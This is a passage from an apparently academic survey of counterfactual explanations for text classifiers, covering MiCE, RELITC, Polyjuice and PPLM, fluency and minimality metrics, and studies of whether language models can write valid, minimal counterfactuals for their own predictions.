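MiCE can replace and insert words, so it has to search the much larger space. Ross and colleagues use two models. The classifier to be explained stays fixed, and an editor proposes changes. The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. MiCE first trains the editor as follows:

1. For each training text, it uses the gradient to measure how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) affects the classifier's score for the label.
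2. It masks the tokens with the largest gradients, between 20% and 55% of the text.
3. It puts the label in front of the masked text and trains T5 to restore what is missing. T5 thus learns which words go with which label.

To explain a prediction, MiCE then edits the text:

1. It puts the contrast label in front of the text and again masks the tokens with the largest gradients.
2. It looks for the smallest share of tokens that it has to mask, using a binary search between 0% and 55%. If a share is large enough to produce a flip, it tries a smaller one, and otherwise a larger one. T5 writes 15 versions for each share.
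3. If any version gets the contrast label, the search stops. Otherwise MiCE keeps the three versions with the highest probability for the contrast label, a technique known as beam search, and starts another round from them. It gives up after three rounds.

The binary search halves a range of 55% four times, which leaves steps of about 3.4%, or eight tokens in a review of 230. The editor can put an original word back into a gap, so the edit may change fewer tokens than were masked. But once MiCE has found a valid edit, it doesn't check which changes it could undo.

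Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on IMDB film reviews, on forum posts from 20 Newsgroups sorted into six topics, and on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. Their minimality score is the word distance, so lower is better. Their fluency score compares how predictable the edited and original texts are to a language model, and 1 means equally predictable.

| Dataset | Flip rate | Minimality | Fluency |
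|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 0.992 | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| RACE | 0.915 | 0.331 | 0.981 |

When the editor learned from the classifier's own predictions, it changed between 17% and 33% of the tokens on average. For a film review of 230 tokens, 17% is about 40 tokens, which is a lot for a minimal edit.

The size of an edit depends partly on the editor, not only on the classifier. Ross and colleagues tested weaker versions of MiCE on the same reviews and the same classifier. With random masking during training, the average edit grew from 17% to 26% of the review. With no label in front of the text during training or editing, it grew to 37%. Every version flipped at least 99% of the predictions. An average edit of 37% therefore doesn't show that so much of the review had to change to flip the prediction, and neither does an average of 17%.

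A comparison with human edits confirms that MiCE missed a smaller valid edit for at least some reviews. Ross and colleagues had 76 reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, and these edits also changed the classifier's prediction. The human edits were smaller on average, with a minimality of 0.149 compared with 0.179 for MiCE's. MiCE also changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed, so the two sets of edits mostly affect different parts of the text.

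Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not minimal "in a precise sense". They wanted to guarantee irreducibility, but the search already required a lot of computation. A full round takes 180 runs of the editor and 180 of the classifier, and a single review takes about 15 seconds.

The very small edits that MiCE found often exposed artefacts. In one enthusiastic review, it changed only the final rating, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to "negative" despite the praise in the rest of the review. Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the text. They found that when the target label was "negative", MiCE removed high ratings such as "10/10" and "8/10" far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest, and that it did the same with low ratings when the target was "positive". No valid edit can be smaller by word count than one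 that changes a single word, and here such an edit shows that the classifier may rely on the score and ignore the rest of the review.

### Why "town" became "house"

Ross and colleagues introduce MiCE with an edit of a RACE passage. The question is how Ann and her children are going to Linda's home, and the options are by bus, by car, on foot and by train. In her letter, Linda promises to "meet you at the train station" and says that "our town is small". The model predicts "by train". To change the prediction to "on foot", MiCE edits the letter so that Linda promises to "meet you at your home on foot" and says that "our house is small".

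Ross and colleagues explain the prediction by saying that the writer talks about meeting Ann at the station and not at her home on foot. This explanation doesn't involve the change from "town" to "house". That change may have helped flip the prediction, or the editor may have made it only because the word was inside a gap. They don't report what the model predicts when "town" is restored, although a single run would settle the question.

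By word distance, the edit makes five changes, four in the first sentence and one in the second. A smaller edit may have been enough. For example, adding "on foot" after "the train station" takes only two insertions and puts the wording of the desired answer into the passage. If that version also flips the prediction, the change of meeting place was unnecessary too, and the explanation about Ann's home would be wrong. A reader who sees only the finished edit can't tell whether the smaller one would have worked.

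### Editing the edited text back

Nobody knows the smallest valid edit of a typical review, so there is usually no standard for measuring an editor. In *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) used the original text as a partial substitute, borrowing the idea from back-translation, which checks a translation by translating it back.

Suppose an editor turns text A into text B, which has a different label. The editor is then given B and has to change the label again. A is a known solution, and it is as far from B as B is from A. If the editor returns a text C that is farther from B than A is, C can't be a minimal edit. This argument assumes that edits are reversible and that distance is the same in both directions, as it is for the number of changed words.

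Writing e(x) for the edited version of x, the inconsistency is

inc(x) = max(0, d(e(e(x)), e(x)) − d(e(x), x)).

For instance, suppose an editor changes one word in a film review, "superb" to "good", and the classifier's prediction becomes negative. If the editor then turns this version into "The film is quick but the acting is great" to make the prediction positive again, it has changed two words when restoring "superb" would have been enough, so the inconsistency is 2 − 1 = 1. If the second edit is shorter than the first, the formula returns 0, because a shorter edit is not evidence of a fault.

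The original text, A, has an advantage over smaller edits that a brute-force search might find. Inserting random characters might also flip a prediction, but an editor that aims for natural text is right to reject that edit. A meets the editor's standard because it is a real text.

Filandrianos and colleagues applied the test to 500 IMDB reviews and the Newsgroups posts, feeding each result back several times. They compared MiCE with Polyjuice and TextFooler, an adversarial attack that replaces influential words with synonyms. The table shows the average number of excess words per step after one, two and nine rounds of feedback.

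| Editor | IMDB, 1 | IMDB, 2 | IMDB, 9 | Newsgroups, 1 | Newsgroups, 2 | Newsgroups, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86 | 5.95 | 4.73 | 11.11 | 7.97 | 6.11 |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 4.65 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

On film reviews, MiCE's first return trip had an excess of less than one word, but the second round must have had an excess of about 11 words, since the figure after two rounds is an average. In the second round, MiCE had to move away from the original label again. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that its edits leave behind remnants of the original text, which still favour the original label and make it easy to return to. MiCE's flip rate on these reviews also fell from 100% to 86% after repeated feedback.

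The Newsgroups figures for MiCE are harder to interpret. Unlike the other two editors, MiCE has to target a specific label, which Filandrianos and colleagues say probably explains its high inconsistency. With six topics, the label it targets when editing its own output may not be the original one. If it targets a different label, A is no longer a known solution, so a longer edit doesn't prove that MiCE missed a shorter one.

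Polyjuice did badly on film reviews because it doesn't use the classifier to choose where to make changes. In 83% of the first two steps, it erased more than 70% of the text, which cut the reviews from about 204 tokens to 29. Its later scores are better, but by then it was editing very short texts.

TextFooler looks almost perfect, but it changed the prediction for only 62% of the reviews on the first attempt. When an editor failed, Filandrianos and colleagues used its smallest unsuccessful edit as B. B then has the same label as A, so A isn't a valid answer to the second task, and a small distance is little evidence of minimality.

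An inconsistency of 0 would not show that the edits are minimal, even with a perfect flip rate, as Filandrianos and colleagues point out. For example, an editor might change "but" to "and" and "superb" to "awful", then reverse both changes when given the result. Each edit changes two words, so the inconsistency is 0, although changing the conjunction was unnecessary both times.

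## Fluency: why the edited text must read naturally

Only one of the one-word edits that flip the invented classifier leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Deleting "superb" gives "The film is slow but the acting is", which fails the fluency condition. The main argument for this condition is that it is harder to tell what caused a prediction to change when the edited sentence is ungrammatical.

### Fluent, coherent and plausible

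Suppose someone changes only "superb" to "awful", which gives "The film is slow but the acting is awful". The edit still flips the prediction, and the sentence is grammatical and fluent. However, it isn't coherent, because "but" leads a reader to expect something good about the acting.

A fluent sentence can also misuse the vocabulary of its field. An editing program changed "the expansion in economic activity is still robust", from the minutes of the committee that sets US interest rates, to "the impact of the response is still robust". A central bank employee who read the result found no errors in the writing except missing capital letters, but wrote that its content was "not clear at all". The edited sentence is implausible, but noticing this takes some knowledge of monetary policy.

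The example comes from *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025). They complain that researchers often ask people to rate these qualities without defining them. One earlier project asked raters how plausible a text was, "mainly in terms of grammar and comprehension", which is closer to fluency. Dobiczek and colleagues defined a plausible text for their own raters as one that resembles real texts from the domain and expresses the sentiment of the contrast label.

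The second half of that definition brings the gold label back in, so the "movie" edit would fail it.

### Broken text as evidence

A flip is evidence that the prediction depended on "superb" only if nothing else relevant changed. Deleting the word removes some praise and also leaves the sentence unfinished. The missing ending doesn't affect the invented classifier, because its score is a sum of weights and the deletion simply lowers it by 2.0. A neural network's output can depend on the missing ending too. If the network learned only from complete reviews, its training did little to determine its output for a review that stops after "is". Such an input is out-of-distribution, or unlike the data the model learned from. Ross and colleagues say that one reason for making MiCE's edits fluent is to be sure that the flips don't come from unnatural text.

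Models can behave strangely on such inputs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested models that predate BERT. They estimated how much a model's confidence would fall without each word, removed the least important word, and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model answered questions about a paragraph. Given the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" was left of the question.

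Questions in this dataset shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and in SNLI, where the model compares two sentences, the shortened sentence averaged 1.5 words. Feng and colleagues gave crowdworkers examples that the models had classified correctly. On the questions, the workers' score fell from 81 with the full text to 32 with the shortened one. For SNLI pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, it fell from 76% to 28%. The workers had no clear preference between the shortened texts and versions with random words removed.

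Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to give low confidence on nonsensical inputs. After they added this training, the shortened questions grew to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

The procedure searched for words it could remove without changing the prediction, so its results are weak evidence of how models respond to a typical broken sentence. It also differs from a counterfactual explanation, which needs an edit that changes the prediction. Still, the results show that a model's output on broken text can be a poor guide to how the model uses normal text.

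Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, came closer to isolating the effect of the damage itself. They removed the same random words from a text in several ways and compared how often the classifier was still right. On film-review sentences, cutting the words out lowered a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than leaving them in place and hiding them from the network's attention mechanism. Since the same words were missing each time, the difference must come from how they were removed.

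Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model often did even worse, by more than 10 points compared with the best method. A language model might well replace "superb" with "dull", which changes what the review says, so this result doesn't show that natural text is less familiar to a classifier than text with gaps.

Hase and colleagues also trained some models on extra copies of the texts with most of the words missing, so that texts with gaps would resemble the training data. They then searched for the removals that most reduced each model's confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search reduced the confidence of ordinary models by 56 points on average, but that of the specially trained models by only 32. The special training lowered accuracy on complete texts by just 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. Part of the 24-point difference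 probably arises because the ordinary models were not trained on texts with gaps. Another part may arise because training on incomplete texts also taught the other models to make predictions from fewer clues.

### The objection that it is still the model's behaviour

Hase and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a classifier's response to broken text is as real as any other response. With a single trained model, they argue, there is no doubt that removing the words caused the prediction to change. A model trained on such texts might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

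An example from Feng and colleagues supports this view. A paragraph says where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without the word "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model still gave the same answer with a confidence of about 0.9. A method that rates "Broncos" as unimportant is therefore correctly describing a flawed model.

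Hase and colleagues still reject out-of-distribution inputs, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. An explanation that instead reflects the model's random starting values misleads people even though it is accurate, which Hase and colleagues call social misalignment. Suppose BERT learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a researcher tests a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the dictionary, so the training data did not determine the model's prediction for it. Two copies of the model with different random starting values could agree on every word in the dictionary and disagree on the symbol.

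This answer seems right for counterfactual explanations, which are supposed to show the reader why the model gave its original prediction. The classifier would have labelled the review negative if the review had ended after "is", but this doesn't establish that the word "superb" caused the positive label, because the broken grammar could have caused the change. A fluent edit can provide the missing evidence. Changing "superb" to "fine" also flips the prediction, and it keeps the sentence grammatical.

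Good English is only a rough guide to whether a text resembles the classifier's training data, though. *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the tweets in a dataset labelled as offensive or not are ungrammatical. For a classifier trained on those tweets, a carefully punctuated sentence may be less typical of the training data than an ungrammatical one. If users will send a classifier garbled text, its developers also need to know how it responds.

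### How Polyjuice, PPLM and RELITC write

Most editing programs use a language model to write fluent text. They differ in how much the classifier being explained influences the writing.

Polyjuice, the GPT-2 model trained on sentence pairs (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), generates edits without using the classifier. The user can choose the type of change, and *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle. The user can also mark the words to replace with a placeholder, but *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some outputs still contained placeholders. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice needs example pairs to learn from, which don't exist for every classification task.

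PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) changes the vectors inside a language model, GPT-2, as it generates text. A second model estimates how well the text fits the contrast label, and PPLM shifts the vectors to improve the fit, while GPT-2 keeps the wording natural. PPLM was not built for counterfactuals, but later methods adapted it for them. It stops at a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence.

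RELITC, by Betti and colleagues, masks influential words and fills the gaps. It uses the same kind of binary search as MiCE but trains BERT as the editor, whereas MiCE trains T5.

RELITC's main innovation is the order in which it fills the gaps. For each gap, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. RELITC computes the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when a few words are much more likely than the rest. It fills the lowest-entropy gap first, then recalculates the entropy of the remaining gaps, so the hardest ones are filled last, when BERT has the most context.

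Masking the most influential words can make the edited text incoherent. In the film review, "superb" has the most influence on the prediction and "but" has none, so a program of this type would mask "superb" and keep "but". BERT then has to find a word that fits the label "negative" even though readers expect praise after "but". "Awful" fits the label but makes the sentence incoherent. To fix this by changing "but" to "and", the program would have to mask a word that doesn't affect the prediction.

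### What a fluent editor can hide

Suppose the invented classifier was trained on reviews copied from web pages, and many of the negative ones still contained "br", left over from the code for a line break. If "br" had a weight of −1.5, adding it to the review would lower the total from +0.8 to −0.7 and flip the prediction. A developer would want to know this, but a language model that writes natural English is very unlikely to add "br", so its edits would probably not reveal the problem.

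The out-of-distribution argument doesn't justify excluding this edit. The sentence with "br" isn't fluent, but the classifier's training data contained the same fragment.

The risk is greatest when the classifier doesn't influence how the texts are generated. Madsen and colleagues point out that Polyjuice generates its texts independently of the classifier and uses the classifier's predictions only to select among them afterwards. If the classifier depends on something that Polyjuice doesn't vary, selecting among the texts won't reveal it. RELITC does somewhat better because the classifier influences which words are masked. If the classifier relied on "br" in a review, RELITC could mask it, and its disappearance would be a useful clue. RELITC would still be unlikely to insert "br" into a review that didn't contain it.

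A fluent editor's flip rate depends on both the classifier and the editor. If the editor finds few valid edits, the classifier may be stable, or the editor's language model may never have generated the words that would change the prediction.

### Perplexity, loss ratios and MAUVE

Having people rate every edit is slow, so researchers usually estimate fluency with a language model. The most common measure is perplexity. The model reads the text from left to right and gives each word xᵢ a probability p based on the words before it. For a text of n words,

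perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

Lower perplexity is supposed to indicate more fluent text. If the words of a four-word sentence have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely options. If the last word had a probability of 1/1024 instead, the perplexity would be 16. That word could be a mistake, but it could also be a correct technical term that was rare in the language model's training data.

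Raw perplexity also depends on the kind of text. Dividing the edited text's perplexity by the original's corrects for some of this, and a ratio of 1 means the edit did not change the perplexity.

MiCE's fluency score is also a ratio, but it uses the words on both sides. Ross and colleagues make one copy of the text for each token, mask a different token in each copy, and measure how well the language model T5 predicts the missing token. The version that Betti and colleagues use for RELITC, with BERT instead of T5, is

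score(x) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | the rest of x), and fluency = score(x′) / score(x),

where N is the number of tokens and tᵢ is the masked one. Both scores are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the edited text is less predictable than the original.

More predictable text isn't always better, as the results of Betti and colleagues show. In one test, short sentences from Yelp reviews that people had rewritten by hand had a ratio of 1.75, worse than RELITC's 1.56 and MiCE's 1.38. People probably don't write worse English than these programs. Their ratio may be worse because they changed 59% of the words, compared with 15% for RELITC and 19% for MiCE, and any word they chose freely could be one to which BERT gave a low probability. On a set of tweets where people had made smaller changes, the human ratio was 1.09, slightly better than MiCE's 1.11.

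At the other extreme, a BERT model without RELITC's extra training filled gaps in the offensive tweets and got ratios of 0.89 and 0.91, depending on the order of filling, which would mean the edits made the tweets more fluent. Betti and colleagues suspect an artefact of their set-up, because the same BERT model filled the gaps and scored the result, and it naturally assigns high probability to words it chose.

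Averages can also mislead. On these tweets, MiCE had a slightly better average ratio than RELITC (1.037 against 1.046), but when Betti and colleagues compared the methods tweet by tweet, RELITC had the better ratio 61% of the time. A few very bad edits probably worsened RELITC's average. Human annotators who compared 100 pairs also found RELITC more fluent in 66% of cases, though they often disagreed with each other.

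MAUVE compares two whole collections of texts, such as all the originals and all the edits. Benoit Cea (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, describes the procedure:

1. An encoder turns every text into a vector, and the program groups similar vectors into clusters.
2. It counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster, which gives a distribution P for the originals and Q for the edits.
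3. It mixes the two distributions in various proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measures how far P and Q each diverge from the mixture.
4. It converts each pair of divergences x and y into a point (exp(−x), exp(−y)) and takes the area under the curve through these points. The area is 1 if the collections have the same distribution.

For example, suppose the originals (P) are split evenly between two clusters, while 90% of the edits (Q) are in the first. An equal mixture of the two, R, has 70% in the first cluster and 30% in the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture is 0.087 for P and 0.116 for Q, which gives the point (0.92, 0.89). Two identical collections would give (1, 1).

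MAUVE compares texts with real ones from the same domain, so it doesn't penalise radiology reports for their usual style. This matters because fluency scores vary widely between domains even before any editing. Benoit Cea reports scores of 256 for English film reviews, 166 for Spanish radiology reports and 1,072 for Chilean tweets. MAUVE is less suited to judging a single sentence, because one broken sentence among a thousand good ones hardly changes the distribution. Benoit Cea nevertheless used it to choose between candidate edits in an extended version of MiCE. He also notes that there is still no generally accepted measure of fluency.

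### Central bank sentences

Dobiczek and colleagues tested how well the automatic measures agree with people's judgment. They used sentences from speeches, minutes and press conferences of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. A RoBERTa classifier labels each sentence "hawkish" if it points to tighter monetary policy, "dovish" if it points to looser policy, and "neutral" otherwise.

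Dobiczek and colleagues gave Polyjuice, PPLM and RELITC five attempts each at changing a sentence's label to a randomly chosen contrast label. From each method's attempts, they kept the valid edit with the highest probability for that label, or a random one if none was valid. They then paid native English speakers to rate the fluency of the edits for 100 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Each of the 300 edits received five ratings, for a total of 1,500. Central bank employees, including staff of the Federal Reserve Board, rated the edits for five of the sentences for both fluency and plausibility.

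| | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 91 | 37 | 101 |
| Perplexity ratio (1 is best) | 1.80 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| Fluency, lay raters | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, central bank staff | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, central bank staff | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

PPLM had by far the best perplexity but the lowest fluency ratings from both groups, while RELITC had the worst perplexity but the highest ratings.

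One possible explanation is that GPT-2 both wrote PPLM's texts and calculated the perplexity. Dobiczek and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other models, one of which was a GPT-2 trained further on financial texts. PPLM's perplexity stayed between 36 and 44, while the other two methods never got below 90, so using the same model for both tasks can't be the whole explanation. The unfinished sentences probably matter more. One PPLM edit ends "for the sake of comparison, a company can be". Each of those words is easy to predict from the ones before it, and perplexity doesn't depend on whether the sentence is finished, but the raters' instructions listed unfinished sentences as a fault.

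Across individual edits, perplexity had almost no correlation with the lay raters' fluency scores (−0.06). Edit distance had a statistically significant but weak correlation (−0.21), accounting for only about 4% of the variation. For the central bank staff, the correlation with edit distance was −0.56, on a much smaller sample. Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that people prefer methods that change little, but some of the correlation may come from PPLM, which changed the text most and also left its sentences unfinished. They acknowledge that the CEval benchmark had a different result on everyday texts, and suggest that small and simple changes are harder to get right in a specialist field.

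The two groups of raters largely agreed about fluency, and their averages differed by at most 0.22 points on the sentences both groups rated. Lay raters therefore seem able to judge the fluency of specialist text. They did not rate plausibility, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed the misused terms.

No method averaged as high as 3 for plausibility, the score for a text with the right sentiment but several mistakes. RELITC and PPLM had learned the vocabulary of monetary policy but used it wrongly. Polyjuice had not learned it and was still rated the most plausible, although more than half of the comments on its edits complained of irrelevant changes. One of its edits contained the phrase "the information was not suggests", and a central bank employee still thought the sentence came across as "a bit more dovish". With only five sentences, the difference between 2.45 and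 2.12 may be chance. The low scores may also partly reflect failed flips, because plausibility required the right sentiment and many edits had not changed the classifier's prediction.

Dobiczek and colleagues then tried a much larger language model, GPT-4o, on 25 sentences. They prompted it with a few example sentences for the original and contrast labels and asked for at most five changes. GPT-4o also had five attempts per sentence.

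| | GPT-4o | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Edit distance | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Perplexity | 74 | 86 | 37 | 87 |

GPT-4o had the highest flip rate, but its edits were more than twice as large as RELITC's. Dobiczek and colleagues thought GPT-4o's sentences were the best of the four, though nobody rated them. One edit changed a remark about the "intensity in the response of monetary policy" into a call for "stronger and more accommodating monetary policy", which is what an economist would expect in a dovish sentence.

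GPT-4o also did best on an automatic measure of faithfulness, although it had no information about the classifier. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute this to the measure depending heavily on the flip rate. They doubt that the edits explain the classifier and think GPT-4o probably introduced its own biases. GPT-4o chose words that sound dovish or hawkish to a competent reader. If the classifier also relied on something no economist would think of, these edits would probably not have revealed it.

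## When a language model writes its own counterfactual

GPT-4o wrote its edits of central bank sentences for a separate RoBERTa classifier. A language model can also classify a text itself and then write the edit that should change its own label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), illustrates this with a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When a clinician asks what would have to be different for the prediction to change, the model's answer is that it would have predicted a low risk if the pressure had been 110.

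A program such as MiCE runs the classifier on an edited text before returning it. The language model in this example answers without this check, so the figure of 110 is only a forecast of its own output. If the forecast is wrong, the model would still predict a high risk at 110. If the forecast is right but 130 would also have been low enough, the answer leads the clinician to overestimate how far the blood pressure would have to fall.

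### Asking again in a new conversation

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests a model's counterfactual by giving the edited text to the same model in a new conversation. In the paper's example, Llama2-70B rejects a CV for a senior software engineering job. Asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it accept, the model changes "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". It accepts the edited CV in a new conversation, so the edit is valid. The conversation has to be new because a chat model that can still see the request might change its answer to comply with it.

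Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the old conversation matters. They tested seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on six datasets. In one dataset, of school mathematics problems, the task was to change a problem so that its answer became a different number. One problem starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box. Adding brownies triples the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms then double the total to 16 pounds. Asked to make the answer 25, Llama 3.1 70B changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer is then 22, but in a new conversation the model answered 26. A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

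In new conversations, no model reached the target answer on more than 13% of these problems. When the earlier conversation stayed in context, the rate rose for all seven models, from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small. The rate could also fall, as it did from 92% to 54% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on sentences from film reviews. A validity figure from a continued conversation is therefore hard to interpret.

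Even a test in a new conversation doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that writing an explanation is another run of the language model, not grounded in the run that made the prediction. Madsen and colleagues point out that such an explanation can still pass the test. If a model imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it edits, its edits will change its own labels. For example, any competent writer can turn a favourable film review into a hostile one, and a competent classifier will label the two versions differently.

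Their results are consistent with this. They tested five models on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions, and pairs of texts in which one may or may not follow from the other. Llama2 and Mistral consistently wrote valid edits only for the film reviews, and Falcon did so for none of the tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

### Every possible house

A new conversation tests validity but not minimality. To measure minimality as well, Mayne and colleagues used inputs that they could list in full. They took three small tables and put each row into words:

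- Income: from a person's age and education, the model predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which gives 1,920 possible people.
- House prices: from the area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, it predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. There are 1,600 possible houses.
- Heart disease: from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, it predicts whether a patient has the disease. There are 1,936 possible patients.

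Each model first classified every possible input, so the researchers could look up whether an edit was valid and find the nearest input with the other label. The predictions didn't need to be true of real houses, since the aim was to explain the model.

They measured distance with Gower's formula, which takes the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's full range and averages over the p features:

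d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − zₖ′| / (maxₖ − minₖ).

The excess distance compares the model's edit z′ with z*, the valid input nearest to the original z:

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*).

For example, DeepSeek-R1 70B classified a house with 8,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors as costing more than $1.5 million. Asked for a version that it would put below that price, it proposed 2,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors. The areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, and the numbers of bathrooms and floors from 1 to 4, so the distance is

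(6,000/9,500 + 0 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.41.

Suppose this edit is valid, but reducing the area to 7,000 square feet would have been enough. The distance to that nearest house is (1,000/9,500) / 4 = 0.03, so the excess distance is 0.38. Opposite corners of the table are a distance of 1 apart.

### Too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues used two prompts. In the unconstrained prompt, they only asked the model for an edit that would change its answer. In the minimal prompt, they explained Gower's formula and asked for an edit that would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". The table shows the percentage of edits that were valid and, in brackets, the average excess distance of the valid edits.

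| Model | Income, unconstrained | Income, minimal | Houses, unconstrained | Houses, minimal | Heart, unconstrained | Heart, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 (0.15) | 50 (0.02) | 100 (0.32) | 15 (0.01) | 100 (0.19) | 32 (0.01) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 (0.14) | 15 (0.03) | 100 (0.41) | 10 (0.01) | 100 (0.30) | 25 (0.01) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 (0.11) | 11 (0.01) | 92 (0.35) | 13 (0.01) | 94 (0.41) | 34 (0.02) |
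| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 (0.06) | 10 (0.01) | 78 (0.30) | 21 (0.03) | 91 (0.30) | 25 (0.01) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 (0.11) | 67 (0.02) | 100 (0.37) | 18 (0.07) | 100 (0.47) | 23 (0.07) |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 (0.15) | 52 (0.03) | 100 (0.38) | 19 (0.05) | 100 (0.34) | 19 (0.01) |
| o3 | 100 (0.16) | 50 (0.02) | 100 (0.42) | 40 (0.01) | 100 (0.50) | 32 (0.02) |

With the unconstrained prompt, nearly all edits were valid but went far past the decision boundary. When asked to make a house expensive, o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, returned the largest possible house (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. A user learns almost nothing about o3's decision boundary from knowing that such a house costs more than $1.5 million.

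With the minimal prompt, average validity fell from 97% to 36% on the income task, and to 20% for houses and 27% for heart disease. The models usually changed the input too little. On average, they found a nearest valid input in 15% of cases, compared with 3% with the unconstrained prompt. The best result for any model on any task was 32%.

The small excess distances under the minimal prompt cover only the valid edits, so they don't show that the model can locate the decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues explain that a cautious edit crosses the boundary only if the original input was already close to it. A rule that always changed the area of a house by 500 square feet, the smallest possible change, would have an excess distance of exactly 0 whenever the edit was valid, even though the rule used no information about the boundary.

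### Could something else explain the failures?

To check whether the results depended on the distance measure, Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B with three other measures. Two scaled each feature by how much it varies, and the third compared sentence embeddings. Validity under the minimal prompt was between 12% and 15% with every measure, and the valid edits were always closer to the optimum than those under the unconstrained prompt. According to the paper, this test used the house price task, but the figures for Gower's distance are identical to those for the income task, so it is unclear which task the test covers.

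None of 20 rewordings of each prompt got Llama to write edits that were both valid and minimal. Making the models' output more random did not remove the trade-off between validity and minimality either.

An unstable decision boundary doesn't seem to explain most of Llama's invalid edits in the income task. Mayne and colleagues had the model classify all the people in the task again with 50 rewordings of the question. Its predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 versions.

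The models might also have been unable to work out the distances. In a separate test, they had to pick the nearest of four houses, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The three reasoning models were right in 98% to 100% of trials, and the other four in 58% to 72%. Poor arithmetic may have held back the weaker models, but it can't explain why o3, which got every trial right, failed on most of the minimal edits.

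Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models fail to predict their own answers. They read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before editing the house examples. The model compared distances competently, but it reasoned about what houses generally cost and never tried to predict its own answer. They then gave it a six-step plan that included imagining each candidate in a new conversation and predicting its own answer. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21% to 23%, and the excess distance also rose. They suggest that the usual training of language models doesn't reward them for predicting their own output in another conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is one model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

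These tables have only two to four features. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on richer inputs, where a valid and minimal edit is harder to find. For text, though, a model can use its knowledge of what words mean, which might make valid edits easier to write.

### Ten models on film reviews and sentence pairs

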